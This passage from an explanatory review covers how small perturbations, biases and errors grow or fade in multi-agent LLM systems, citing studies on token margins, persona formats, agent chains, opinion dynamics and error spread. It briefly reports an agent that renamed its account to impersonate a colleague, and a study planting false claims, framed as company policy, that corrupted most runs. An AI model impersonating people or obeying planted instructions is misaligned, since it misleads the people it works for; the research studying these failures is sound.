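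To test whether the margin explains this, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai computed the direction in which the gap between the top two tokens shrinks fastest. Nudges in that direction changed the text in 43.3% of 360 trials, while equally large nudges in the opposite direction changed it in 2.5%. The new token was usually one the model had already ranked near the top. The margin is still only a rough warning sign, because across the main experiment, a score combining it with the size and direction of the nudge had a correlation of 0.31 with whether the text changed.

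Early tokens with wide margins might be mostly punctuation, which would make the comparison unfair, so the researchers repeated it with words only. They then repeated it with other cases, a smaller model, and neutral names for the committee members ("Agent 1" to "Agent 5").

| Check | Text changed, narrow margin | Text changed, wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 136 of 1,260 (10.8%) | 0 of 1,260 |
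| Five other policy cases | 542 of 3,640 (14.9%) | 3 of 1,820 (0.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53 of 308 (17.2%) | 0 of 154 |
| Neutral names | 56 of 1,092 (5.1%) | 3 of 1,092 (0.3%) |

The contrast held every time, but the thousands of trials make the rates look more precise than they are. In the main experiment, all the trials come from five turns of one discussion, which contain ten narrow-margin tokens. Another ten tokens could give quite a different rate.

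Three of the 15 altered discussions that Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed to the end reached a different decision. As a control, they continued 16 discussions without altering them, and all 16 reproduced every later turn exactly. Because the reference discussion was fixed and the disturbance happened only once, the three cases are clear evidence that altering one turn can change a committee's decision. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers selected the 15 discussions and the sample is small. Even if it had been random, the true share could be anywhere between about 7% and 45%.

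The follow-up has no matched test of an agent working alone, which the researchers list as future work.

### Whether "chaos" is the right word

In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but never settles down or repeats itself. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the usual test, which is whether a tiny difference $\delta$ between two starting points grows exponentially:

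$$\lVert \delta(t) \rVert \approx \lVert \delta(0) \rVert\, e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

Here $\lambda$ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. Shimao and colleagues call their slope "Lyapunov-style" and use "chaos" as a label in their supplementary tables. However, they state that they have not proved mathematical chaos and that the slope is a practical index of instability.

That caution is justified. Chaos is possible when the distance is bounded, but the bound makes the exponent hard to measure, because exponential growth is visible only while the distance is far below its limit. At a slope of 0.0947, a distance of 0.2 grows to the maximum of 0.99 in 17 rounds. Twenty rounds are also very few for estimating a long-run rate, and rewording a sentence can't produce an arbitrarily small perturbation.

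There is also good evidence that committees settle, which a chaotic system doesn't do. In IM-01, a majority of the members preferred the same option by round 1 when they had no roles, and usually by round 2 or 3 when they had them. However, no stable majority formed in 10 to 20% of the runs with roles. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of three agents that began with different answers. By round 12, about 94 to 99% of the groups were unanimous, and few agents were still changing their answers. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous chose the initial majority's answer on 73 to 83% of the questions.

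Two discussions can move further apart even as the agents within each one come to agree. Suppose that by round 3 one run leans slightly towards A, at (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), and another slightly towards B, at (0.35, 0.45, 0.20). Each committee then moves further towards the option it already favours, and in round 20 they are at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The distance has grown from 0.14 to 0.99, a slope of 0.11, which is steeper than any in the HL-01 table, even though both discussions settled. Physicists call a system with several resting states *multistable*. A small push matters only near the boundary between those states, so the committee is sensitive while it is undecided and stable afterwards.

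Multistability would also help explain a result that seems to contradict Shimao and colleagues. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange messages over various networks and scored the opinion in each message. Disagreement within the group shrank exponentially, and the final consensus depended mainly on the subject and the models' own biases, with little effect from the agents' starting opinions. If a model leans strongly one way, there may be only one resting state, and every discussion ends there. Shimao and colleagues chose options meant to be balanced, which probably puts their committees close to a boundary between resting states. Their results are therefore a poor guide to cases with an obvious answer.

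The evidence for chaos is somewhat stronger inside a single model. Jaca and colleagues added tiny random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer using greedy decoding. In about 90% of the pairs of runs, the text stayed the same for a while, and the internal states sometimes moved closer together. Then one token changed, and the distance between the states rose sharply until it reached its limit. They also found that the internal states trace a path that is neither periodic nor random, similar to the paths of known chaotic systems.

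But because of the jump, exponential curves fitted the distances badly, and Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent. They counted the tokens until the first difference instead. They also limited how far back the model could read. At some intermediate limits the runs never diverged, because the altered prompt dropped out of view before it could change a token.

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) uses "chaos" more narrowly, to describe how rounding errors pass through a model's layers while it computes one token. Most tiny changes to the input disappeared in rounding, and a few were magnified enormously. Near an artificial tie between two tokens, the researchers varied the input over a grid in steps of $10^{-10}$, and the winning token differed between about 16% of neighbouring pairs of points. This helps explain why tied tokens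 flip so unpredictably, but it involves no discussion or growth over time.

Farid (2026) explains in the review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* why the standard theory fits generated text poorly. The state of the system is the whole context, which gets longer with every token, so the system can never return to an earlier state. Farid writes that the exponent for text generation "has not been measured". In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) found positive exponents and other signs of true chaos, but in an artificial version of generation that feeds back an average over possible tokens instead of picking one.

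For committees, "unstable" or "sensitive to small changes" describes the evidence better than "chaotic". Varying the size of the starting difference could show whether "chaotic" is ever justified. If differences grow exponentially, making the starting difference ten times smaller delays a given separation by a fixed time, $\ln 10/\lambda$, which is 24 rounds at a slope of 0.0947. If runs separate only when a near-tie between tokens flips, a difference ten times smaller flips about a tenth as many tokens, so separation takes roughly ten times longer. Jaca and colleagues could not make this comparison because their usable changes spanned only a factor of two. Smaller changes were lost to rounding in the 16-bit format, and larger ones changed the first token. Running the model in FP32 would widen that range.

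## Testing whether interaction amplifies or damps a difference

To measure what interaction adds to a difference, a tester subtracts the effect of the same perturbation in a control setting, where the agent works alone or its partner follows a fixed rule. Two studies from October 2026 made such comparisons, and their main results point in opposite directions.

### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each prompt contained a short persona with instructions to maximise long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table.

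The control setting had four fixed opponents. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one ("tit-for-tat") cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In the interacting setting, two copies of the same model played each other. Each condition had 30 runs. The researchers defined the effect of interaction as

$$A = \left|\bar Y_1^{\text{live}} - \bar Y_0^{\text{live}}\right| - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o=1}^{4}\left|\bar Y_1^{\,o} - \bar Y_0^{\,o}\right|$$

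where $\bar Y_0$ and $\bar Y_1$ are the average cooperation rates under two formats, and $o$ runs over the fixed opponents.

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when their persona was written as prose and in 23.0% when it was written as a list, a difference of 75.2 percentage points. Against the fixed opponents, the same format change moved cooperation by an average of 27.1 points. Interaction therefore added 48.1 points (95% confidence interval 32.7 to 62.2). The table gives the change in cooperation against fixed opponents, then the change between two copies of the model.

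| Formats compared (change in points) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose and list | 27.1 → 75.2 | 31.5 → 77.7 | 7.0 → 35.7 | 10.1 → 1.3 |
| Prose and table | 58.9 → 1.2 | 42.9 → 14.3 | 7.4 → 36.0 | 5.5 → 7.7 |
| List and table | 31.8 → 74.0 | 24.4 → 63.3 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 5.4 → 6.3 |

The earlier result, amplification in three model families and damping in a fourth, comes from comparing prose with the list. Comparing prose with the table changes the result for GPT-5.2 from amplification to damping. The model played very differently with these two formats against fixed opponents, but two copies of it playing each other cooperated almost all the time with either format.

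A likely explanation is that pairs in this game tend to keep cooperating or keep defecting, so the game has more than one resting state, like the committees in the previous section. A change of persona has a much larger effect than it would against a fixed opponent if it pushes a pair from one state to the other, and almost no effect if the pair stays in the same state.

The researchers also varied the description of the game and the format of its history, for a total of 48 combinations of model and comparison. Interaction amplified the difference in 9, damped it in 15 and had no detectable effect in 24. They didn't adjust the confidence intervals for the number of comparisons, so two or three of the 24 detected effects could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for 10 of the 15 cases of damping, but in 9 of those 10 the change had moved cooperation by less than 12 points even against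 fixed opponents.

### Was the change small, and was the control fair?

The persona written as a list differs slightly from the one written as prose. In the prose, a subordinate clause says the player adjusts its strategy "while staying competitive". In the list, staying strategic and competitive is a separate command with as much weight as the others. A careful human player might reasonably play more aggressively after reading the list, so this change fails a strict test of harmlessness.

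The table, however, uses almost the same words as the list, with a label in front of each line. GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more when given the table than when given the list, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 63 points more, so layout alone strongly affects these models' choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the same way with both formats and cooperated about 36 points less than with prose, so wording is the likelier cause of its change.

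The control games also differed from live play in ways other than the partner's behaviour. Both players had the new persona in live play, but only one had it in the control games. The prompts also described the opponent differently, as following an unknown fixed policy in the control games and as another model with the same prompt framing in live play. That description alone might make a model cooperate more or less. Some of the measured amplification may therefore come from changing both players' personas or from the description, rather than from the exchange of moves.

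A fairer test would give the new persona to only one player, describe the partner in the same words throughout, and compare live games with games against a recording of the partner's moves. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, used recordings in an experiment with copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One copy received messages from another, and a certain category of output became about 21 points more common in the receiver than in the sender. Recorded messages from a third copy had about the same effect (22 points), while giving the receiver more of its own earlier text had little effect (3 points). This rules out the explanation that any extra text would produce the difference. The experiment is weak evidence about feedback, though, because the live sender ignored all replies, much as a recording would.

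Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Rewriting the personas from bullets to prose changed whom GPT-5.2 agents responded to, although they chose the same type of action (such as posting or replying) in 99.7% of paired decisions. After 15 rounds, their tendency to interact with agents who shared their opinion was clearly weaker, by 0.194 on a scale where 0 means that opinion plays no part and 1 means that they interact only with agents who share their opinion. This measure didn't change significantly with two of the other three models. The simulation has no control on a common scale, so it shows that a persona's format can affect a whole network, but not that interaction amplified the effect.

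### A shift that shrank along a chain

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) studied chains of three agents that judged 32 campaigns to recall Taiwanese officials in 2025. Every agent received the same Wikipedia articles and posts from the officials' own Facebook pages as evidence. Each agent gave a score and passed it to the next agent with its confidence and a short reason. The researchers converted the scores to a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly for). The chains used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in nine combinations.

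In some runs, the first agent also saw ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall. Its score was 0.171 higher than in matched chains where no agent saw the comments. The difference fell to 0.105 for the second agent and 0.078 for the third, less than half its original size. A mostly anti-recall set of comments had a weaker effect, which also shrank along the chain (−0.066, −0.058, −0.047).

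The shift shrank because the later agents partly returned to their own reading of the evidence. Hsu and colleagues knew what each model concluded from the official evidence alone, and in 366 of 576 handoffs the incoming score differed from the receiving model's conclusion. The receiving agent then changed the score 42% of the time, and on average it moved 24% of the way back to its own conclusion. It made larger corrections when the disagreement was larger. Agents copied the incoming score more often when it came from the same model (76%) than when it came from a different one (53%).

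Most of the remaining influence came from the written reasons. The later agents' scores were 0.097 higher than the ones they gave from the evidence alone when they saw the full message, 0.067 higher when they saw the reason without numbers, and 0.021 higher when they saw only the score and confidence. A written reason can also reveal which side its author is on, so these results don't show that the arguments themselves persuaded the later agents.

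Someone reading the logs would have had trouble finding the source of the shift. A judge model found that only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons restated a specific claim from the comments. The agents whose reasons restated no specific claim still shifted by 0.147. Their reasons became more negative in tone, but a change in tone is much harder to trace to a particular comment.

The effect of the comments depended on which model came first. They moved Claude by 0.28, GPT by 0.17 and Gemini by only 0.07. The order of the models made no detectable difference to how much of the shift survived, though with only 32 cases, Hsu and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. This result need not contradict the credit decisions described earlier, where reordering the agents changed approval rates by more than 20 points, because the two studies measured different things. Hsu and colleagues tested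 whether order changes the effect of the comments. When they instead compared the scores with each agent's own conclusion from the evidence, the orders did differ (p = 0.001). They think this reflects how the chains behave even without the comments.

The set-up favoured damping because every agent had the full evidence and a prompt that introduced the earlier judgment with the words "for reference only; form your own judgment from the evidence". In an additional run where all three agents saw the comments, the later agents' shift was 0.032 larger. The study also tested deliberate influence, in the form of ten partisan comments, rather than a harmless change. Its relevance to rounding differences and rewordings depends on whether they spread in the same way.

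### Why averaging damps a difference

Researchers who study how opinions spread among people have a simple model of this behaviour. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule states that each agent's next opinion is a compromise between what it hears and where it started:

$$x_i(k+1) = \lambda \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(k) + (1-\lambda)\, x_i(0)$$

Here $x_i(k)$ is agent $i$'s opinion in round $k$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to agent $j$. Each agent's weights are never negative and add up to 1. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how open the agent is to others. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent is not drawn back toward its starting opinion in later rounds, and the formula becomes the older DeGroot rule.

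Suppose three agents all rate a proposal at 0.5 and give equal weight to all three opinions, including their own, with $\lambda = 0.6$. In one run, a rounding difference makes one agent write 0.8 in its opening message, although its own reading of the case is still 0.5. The group average is then 0.6 instead of 0.5. In the next round, every agent's rating is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56, followed by 0.536 and 0.522 in the two rounds after that. The average's distance from 0.5 shrinks by 40% per round.

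If a lasting change, such as a reworded prompt, instead raises that agent's own reading to 0.8, the agent settles at 0.68 and the other two at 0.56. The group average stays at 0.6, so the discussion spreads the difference among the agents without reducing it.

Under this rule, every new opinion is a weighted average, so no agent's opinion can differ between two runs by more than the largest difference at the start. The group average can still move further if the other agents give the altered agent extra weight. If they follow it completely, the average goes to 0.8.

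In a chain, the rule multiplies a difference by $\lambda$ at each handoff. Hsu and colleagues measured shifts that imply a $\lambda$ of 0.61 at the first handoff and 0.74 at the second. If $\lambda$ stayed at 0.74, a fifth agent would still show a shift of about 0.04. Three agents are too few to tell whether the shift would eventually vanish.

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured a similar quantity directly. They showed an agent five answers to questions about a human value, such as social power or detachment, and made some of the answers extreme. They fitted a line relating the agent's own score to the average score of the answers it had read. Averaged over 56 values, the slope ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, so an agent's score shifted by about a third to three fifths as much as the average it had read.

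The slope also predicted how long a disturbance lasted in a larger system, where each layer of five agents read the previous layer's answers. The disturbance faded within the early rounds for a value with a slope of 0.28 but persisted for one with a slope of 0.98. Multiplying the difference by the slope at each layer gives the same pattern, since three more layers would leave 2% of it at the lower slope and 94% at the higher one.

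Liu and colleagues also found a chain with almost no damping. A planner, a drafter and a reviser wrote a piece together, and only the planner's instructions favoured a particular value. For the two values tested, the effect weakened by at most 0.11 points on a rating scale by the end, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ close to 1 in the rule. The drafter and reviser probably had no independent view to return to, because their job was to carry out the plan.

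### Opinions that leave the starting range

The Friedkin–Johnsen rule also implies that opinions stay within the range where they began. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) tested this in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* with three agents that diagnosed diseases from symptoms over five rounds of discussion. An agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the starting range in 77% of runs with Llama 3.1 70B, and in about a quarter of runs with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. In one Llama run, it climbed from 0.60 to 0.93.

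Pokharel and Dantu explain it with a *hidden anchor*, an opinion $b_i$ that the agent never stated at the start but moves towards in every round:

$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) - \alpha \sum_{j} \big(x_i(k) - x_j(k)\big) - \beta_i\big(x_i(k) - b_i\big)$$

The sum covers the agents whose answers agent $i$ can see, $\alpha$ is the pull of those agents, and $\beta_i$ is the pull of the anchor. To check that the anchors weren't just fitted to noise, the researchers estimated them from two runs and used them to predict a third. For Llama, the anchor model explained 44% of the variance in the changes from round to round, against about 5% for the simpler rules. It did no better than those rules for Qwen and much worse for gpt-oss. The evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes from one language model on one task.

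Where anchors exist, they don't necessarily amplify differences between runs. Two runs with the same anchors can both move far from where they started and still end up in the same place. With Llama's average anchor pull of 0.34, a difference in the group average would shrink by about a third per round. Anchors also don't make a group more accurate. Llama's opinions moved the most, and its groups reached the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

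### When conformity crosses a threshold

Averaging can't explain amplification, but a choice between two options can. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a model that physicists developed for magnets. Each agent picks one of two options, which count as −1 and +1, and $m$ is the average choice. In a large group of identical agents,

$$m(t+1) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{J\,m(t) + h}{T}\right)$$

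where $J$ is the total pull of the other agents, $h$ is the agent's own lean and $T$ is the amount of randomness, which Okawa equates with the sampling temperature. The behaviour changes at $J/T = 1$.

Two runs of agents with no lean ($h = 0$) start almost evenly split, at $m = 0.01$ and $m = -0.01$. If $J/T$ is 0.5, the difference between them halves every round until it disappears. If $J/T$ is 2, the difference doubles each round at first, and after ten rounds the groups are at 0.96 and −0.96, close to opposite unanimous decisions. Once a group has settled, a new disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size each round. The formula therefore reproduces the multistability described in the previous section.

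The result changes when the agents share a slight lean. With $J/T = 2$ and $h/T = 0.1$, both runs end at about 0.97. Interaction has removed the difference between the runs and turned a slight preference into near-unanimity. A tester who only compared runs would find this group very stable and miss the strongly amplified bias that appears when the group is compared with a lone agent.

Okawa found this kind of lock-in in groups that recommended investments and groups that judged other models' answers. At temperatures below 0.5, the groups reached a biased consensus, such as a portfolio concentrated in American shares, within one or two rounds of discussion. At higher temperatures the bias was weaker. A low temperature also makes a lone agent pick its favourite option more consistently, so a fair test compares the first round, when the agents answer independently, with the last round at the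 same temperature.

The threshold is less certain than the lock-in. Okawa tested groups of about three to ten agents, and for groups that small the model predicts a gradual change rather than a sharp one. On a task about gender stereotypes, the estimated conformity of the GPT models was also negative, meaning they tended to move away from the majority. Groups of GPT-4.1 Nano still locked into a bias on that task, perhaps because the individual agents already leaned strongly toward it.

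Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek reached a weaker consensus than groups of a single model. This result and the mixed committee's steep divergence slope in the previous section could both be right, because mixing models may keep a group from settling quickly and so give its runs more time to diverge. Hsu and colleagues found no clear difference between mixed and single-model chains.

### Larger groups repeat themselves more

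*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of two to many thousands of agents. In each step of the game, two random members each choose one of two words, and both gain points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded each model's word probabilities for every possible memory, then sampled words from those tables instead of running the model again.

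Some groups of 24 agents strengthened a preference their members already had, some developed one that individual agents lacked, and some settled on the word that individual agents liked less. Choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his", although individual agents had almost the same preferences across all four models. Group size could also reverse the result. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

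In small groups, chance decided many outcomes, because a word that gained an early lead soon filled most agents' memories. As groups grew, the same word won more often, until every group that reached agreement chose it. This took two Llama agents for one pair of words and roughly 10,000 Qwen agents for another.

Increasing the group's size therefore damps random differences and amplifies systematic ones. In a large enough group, a new seed no longer changes the result. In the standard version of this game, each agent has a fixed preference and the favoured word always wins in a large group. A rewording that moves the preference for one word from 51% to 49% changes a lone agent's choices by only 2 percentage points, but it makes a large group always settle on the other word, which a tester who varies only the seed would never discover.

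Longer conversations also tend to end in similar states. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Two copies of one model ended in a style typical of that model, and the runs repeated with three seeds ended in similar regions. Physicists call such an end state an *attractor*. When two different models talked, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than those from their separate conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most.

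These attractors are patterns in style more than in decisions. Models such as Gemini and GPT tended to soften the position they had to defend, while Grok held an extreme position throughout. Similar-sounding transcripts are therefore poor evidence that two runs reached the same conclusion.

### Which effect to expect

The table lists the conditions that should help a tester predict the direction, with a judgment of how far the evidence supports each one.

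| Condition | Likely effect on a difference between runs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Later agents have the evidence and judge it themselves | Damping | Moderate: a controlled study with three models, but its prompt encouraged independence |
| Later agents only carry out or edit earlier work | Little damping | Weak: one writing chain and two values |
| Undecided agents that strongly follow each other | Amplification | Moderate: clear in theory and consistent with the Prisoner's Dilemma results, but with an imperfect control |
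| All agents share a clear lean | Damping, often with a stronger bias | Moderate: two studies agree, mostly on simple choices |
| A large group | Damping of random differences; amplification of small systematic ones near a tipping point | Good in simulations of a word game, but weak for working systems |
| A mix of models | Unclear | Mixed results |

Model family alone is a poor guide to whether interaction will amplify or damp a difference, since GPT-5.2 amplified one change of format and almost erased another. It is better to start by running each agent alone on the same case. If the agents split almost evenly, small differences are most worth testing, and the tester should vary the wording as well as the seed. If nearly all of them agree, the group will probably give the same answer each time, and it is more useful to check whether that answer is more extreme than the agents' individual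 answers.

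## Following an error through a long run or a network of agents

Comparing runs with each other can't reveal a mistake they all share. To predict how many runs will end badly, a tester needs to know how often errors occur and what happens to them afterwards.

### From an error rate to a failure rate

Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability $p$, independently of all the other steps. The chance of at least one error in $n$ steps is

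$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An error rate of 1% sounds low, but over 100 steps it gives a 63% chance of at least one error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps $H$ that an agent can complete without error with probability $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Error rate per step | Steps until half of all runs contain an error |
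|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 139 |
| 0.1% | 693 |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can finish without a mistake, though the improvement looks small in a test of single steps.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that nobody repairs them and that every one of them matters. All three assumptions fail in practice.

Errors tend to cluster. Suppose the average error rate is still 1%, but errors come in bursts of five. A run of 100 steps still contains one error on average, but only about 18% of runs contain any at all. A tester who puts the average error rate from logs into the formula can therefore greatly overestimate how many runs go wrong.

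Agents also repair some errors. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately damaged messages between agents. In 110 runs of administrative tasks on a website, they deleted a message that carried a tool's result. The agents later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs in which the agents received no other table failed.

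Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a simple model with illustrative probabilities to show how much repair matters. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing and a probability $r$ of becoming clean again. Within 100 steps, about 95% of runs are contaminated at least once, whatever the value of $r$. Without repair, 11% of runs avoid failure over those steps, compared with 64% when $r$ is 25%. Frequent repair also helps to explain how a system that checked for errors and voted on each step could finish a task of a million steps.

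Some errors make no difference to the result. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a damaged message visibly affected later work in some runs, and about 10% of those runs still completed the task.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

One reason errors cluster is that a model may make more of them after reading its earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. All the models answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest almost always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

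Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it contains errors. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, the same models made more mistakes. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a pattern of errors in its context.

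Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Telling models to check their earlier answers was much less reliable, because the checking used up the context and introduced new mistakes. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

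The result for reasoning models is encouraging, since most capable agents now reason before they act, but it may not carry over to real work. In the running-total task, the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and it didn't need to because every word was still in the context. An agent halfway through rewriting a program, however, has to build on its earlier changes, including the wrong ones.

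Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake. They estimate that this pattern accounts for 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These are rough estimates, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it.

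Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Lee that compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task. After a tool call that departed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain this, because the comparison was between runs of the same task. However, some of the later departures may not be errors, since an unusual call can leave the agent in a situation where the usual next step no longer makes sense.

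Self-conditioning does not change the chance of making at least one error. If $\lambda_t$ is the chance of a first error at step $t$, given that there has been none so far, that chance is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-\lambda_t)$$

and every $\lambda_t$ refers to a record that is still clean. Self-conditioning affects what happens after the first error. It makes further errors more likely and a return to correct work less likely, so it matters most in tasks where an agent could otherwise recover.

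### Finding where an error began

A run often fails visibly long after the step that caused the failure. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up. It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

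To see how common such delays are, they had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, with a separate instance reading each run from start to finish. In the larger of the two collections, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from there to the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 runs, an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on. The researchers did not have people annotate the same runs with the same instructions, but for 88 runs they could compare where Claude placed the start of the error with the step that people had earlier marked as decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 59% of cases. When Claude chose an earlier step, it was usually because the plan already contained the wrong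 assumption.

In 29 runs, agents or tools noticed that something was wrong, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief. This is weak evidence of how often agents repair errors in general, because all 95 runs in the sample had failed, which excludes any run where an agent removed the error and finished the task. The same caution applies to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studied 3,211 failed discussions. It traces most of these failures to problems with correcting errors and reaching decisions, rather than to isolated mistakes in the first round. Many problems appeared only after the agents had read each other's answers.

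Sometimes no agent wrote the wrong answer. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent, and in 25 of these the control program then printed its own final answer. For 21 of those 25 runs, the public dataset that contains them lists an agent other than the lead agent as the one at fault. A tester should therefore check that a model wrote the final answer before asking which agent was at fault.

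### A model of how errors spread

In a network, one agent can pass an error to several others at once. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a model similar to those used for infectious diseases. It follows a single false claim, such as a wrong software version. An agent has *adopted* the claim if its output states the claim or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

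Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the claim in round $t$, and let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s output and 0 if it doesn't. The model's two parameters are $\beta$, the per-round probability that an agent adopts the claim from one agent that holds it, and $\delta$, the per-round probability that an agent holding the claim drops it.

Agent $j$ fails to pass on the claim with probability $1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)$. If the agents' influences are independent, the probability that all of them fail is the product of these terms, and one minus that product is the probability that at least one succeeds. An agent holds the claim in the next round if it already held it and didn't drop it, or if it didn't hold it and has just adopted it:

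$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_j \big(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

While the claim is still rare, all the $s_i$ are small and their products are negligible. The equation then simplifies to

$$s_i(t+1) \approx (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \beta\sum_j a_{ij}\,s_j(t)$$

Written for all the agents at once, this multiplies the list of probabilities by the matrix $(1-\delta)I+\beta A$ in every round, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ is the table of all the $a_{ij}$. How fast the list grows depends on the *spectral radius* of $A$, written $\rho(A)$, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If every agent reads exactly $k$ others, the spectral radius is $k$. In the long run, the list grows by a factor of $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$ per round, so a rare claim spreads if

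$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

Take five agents who all read each other. Each reads four others, so $\rho(A)=4$. For networks of this type, Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta=0.37$ and $\delta=0.025$, so $\beta\rho(A)$ is 1.48, about 60 times $\delta$. If one agent starts with the false claim, the expected number of agents holding it after one round is

$$(1-0.025) + 4\times 0.37 = 2.455$$

The full equation gives 3.9 agents after two rounds and 4.6 after three. If the agents were more sceptical, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the growth factor would be 0.9 and the claim would slowly die out.

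The researchers estimated these values by planting a plausible but outdated claim about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, then running six widely used multi-agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the claim, even in some systems with a reviewer. The equation fitted the curves well, but a good fit was easier to achieve because each type of network had its own $\beta$ and $\delta$. The estimates of $\delta$ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim. With values that low, nearly any network in which agents can influence each other in a loop will exceed the threshold, so the criterion does little to distinguish safer designs from riskier ones.

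How far a claim spreads also depends on its wording. In a separate test on LangChain, one of the six frameworks, a bare false claim in a message corrupted the final result in 0 to 3% of runs, depending on the type of task. When the researchers presented the claim as company policy or something similar, it corrupted the result in 85 to 97% of runs. A value of $\beta$ measured with one message therefore can't describe a network in general. The researchers' message-checking layer prevented most of these failures.

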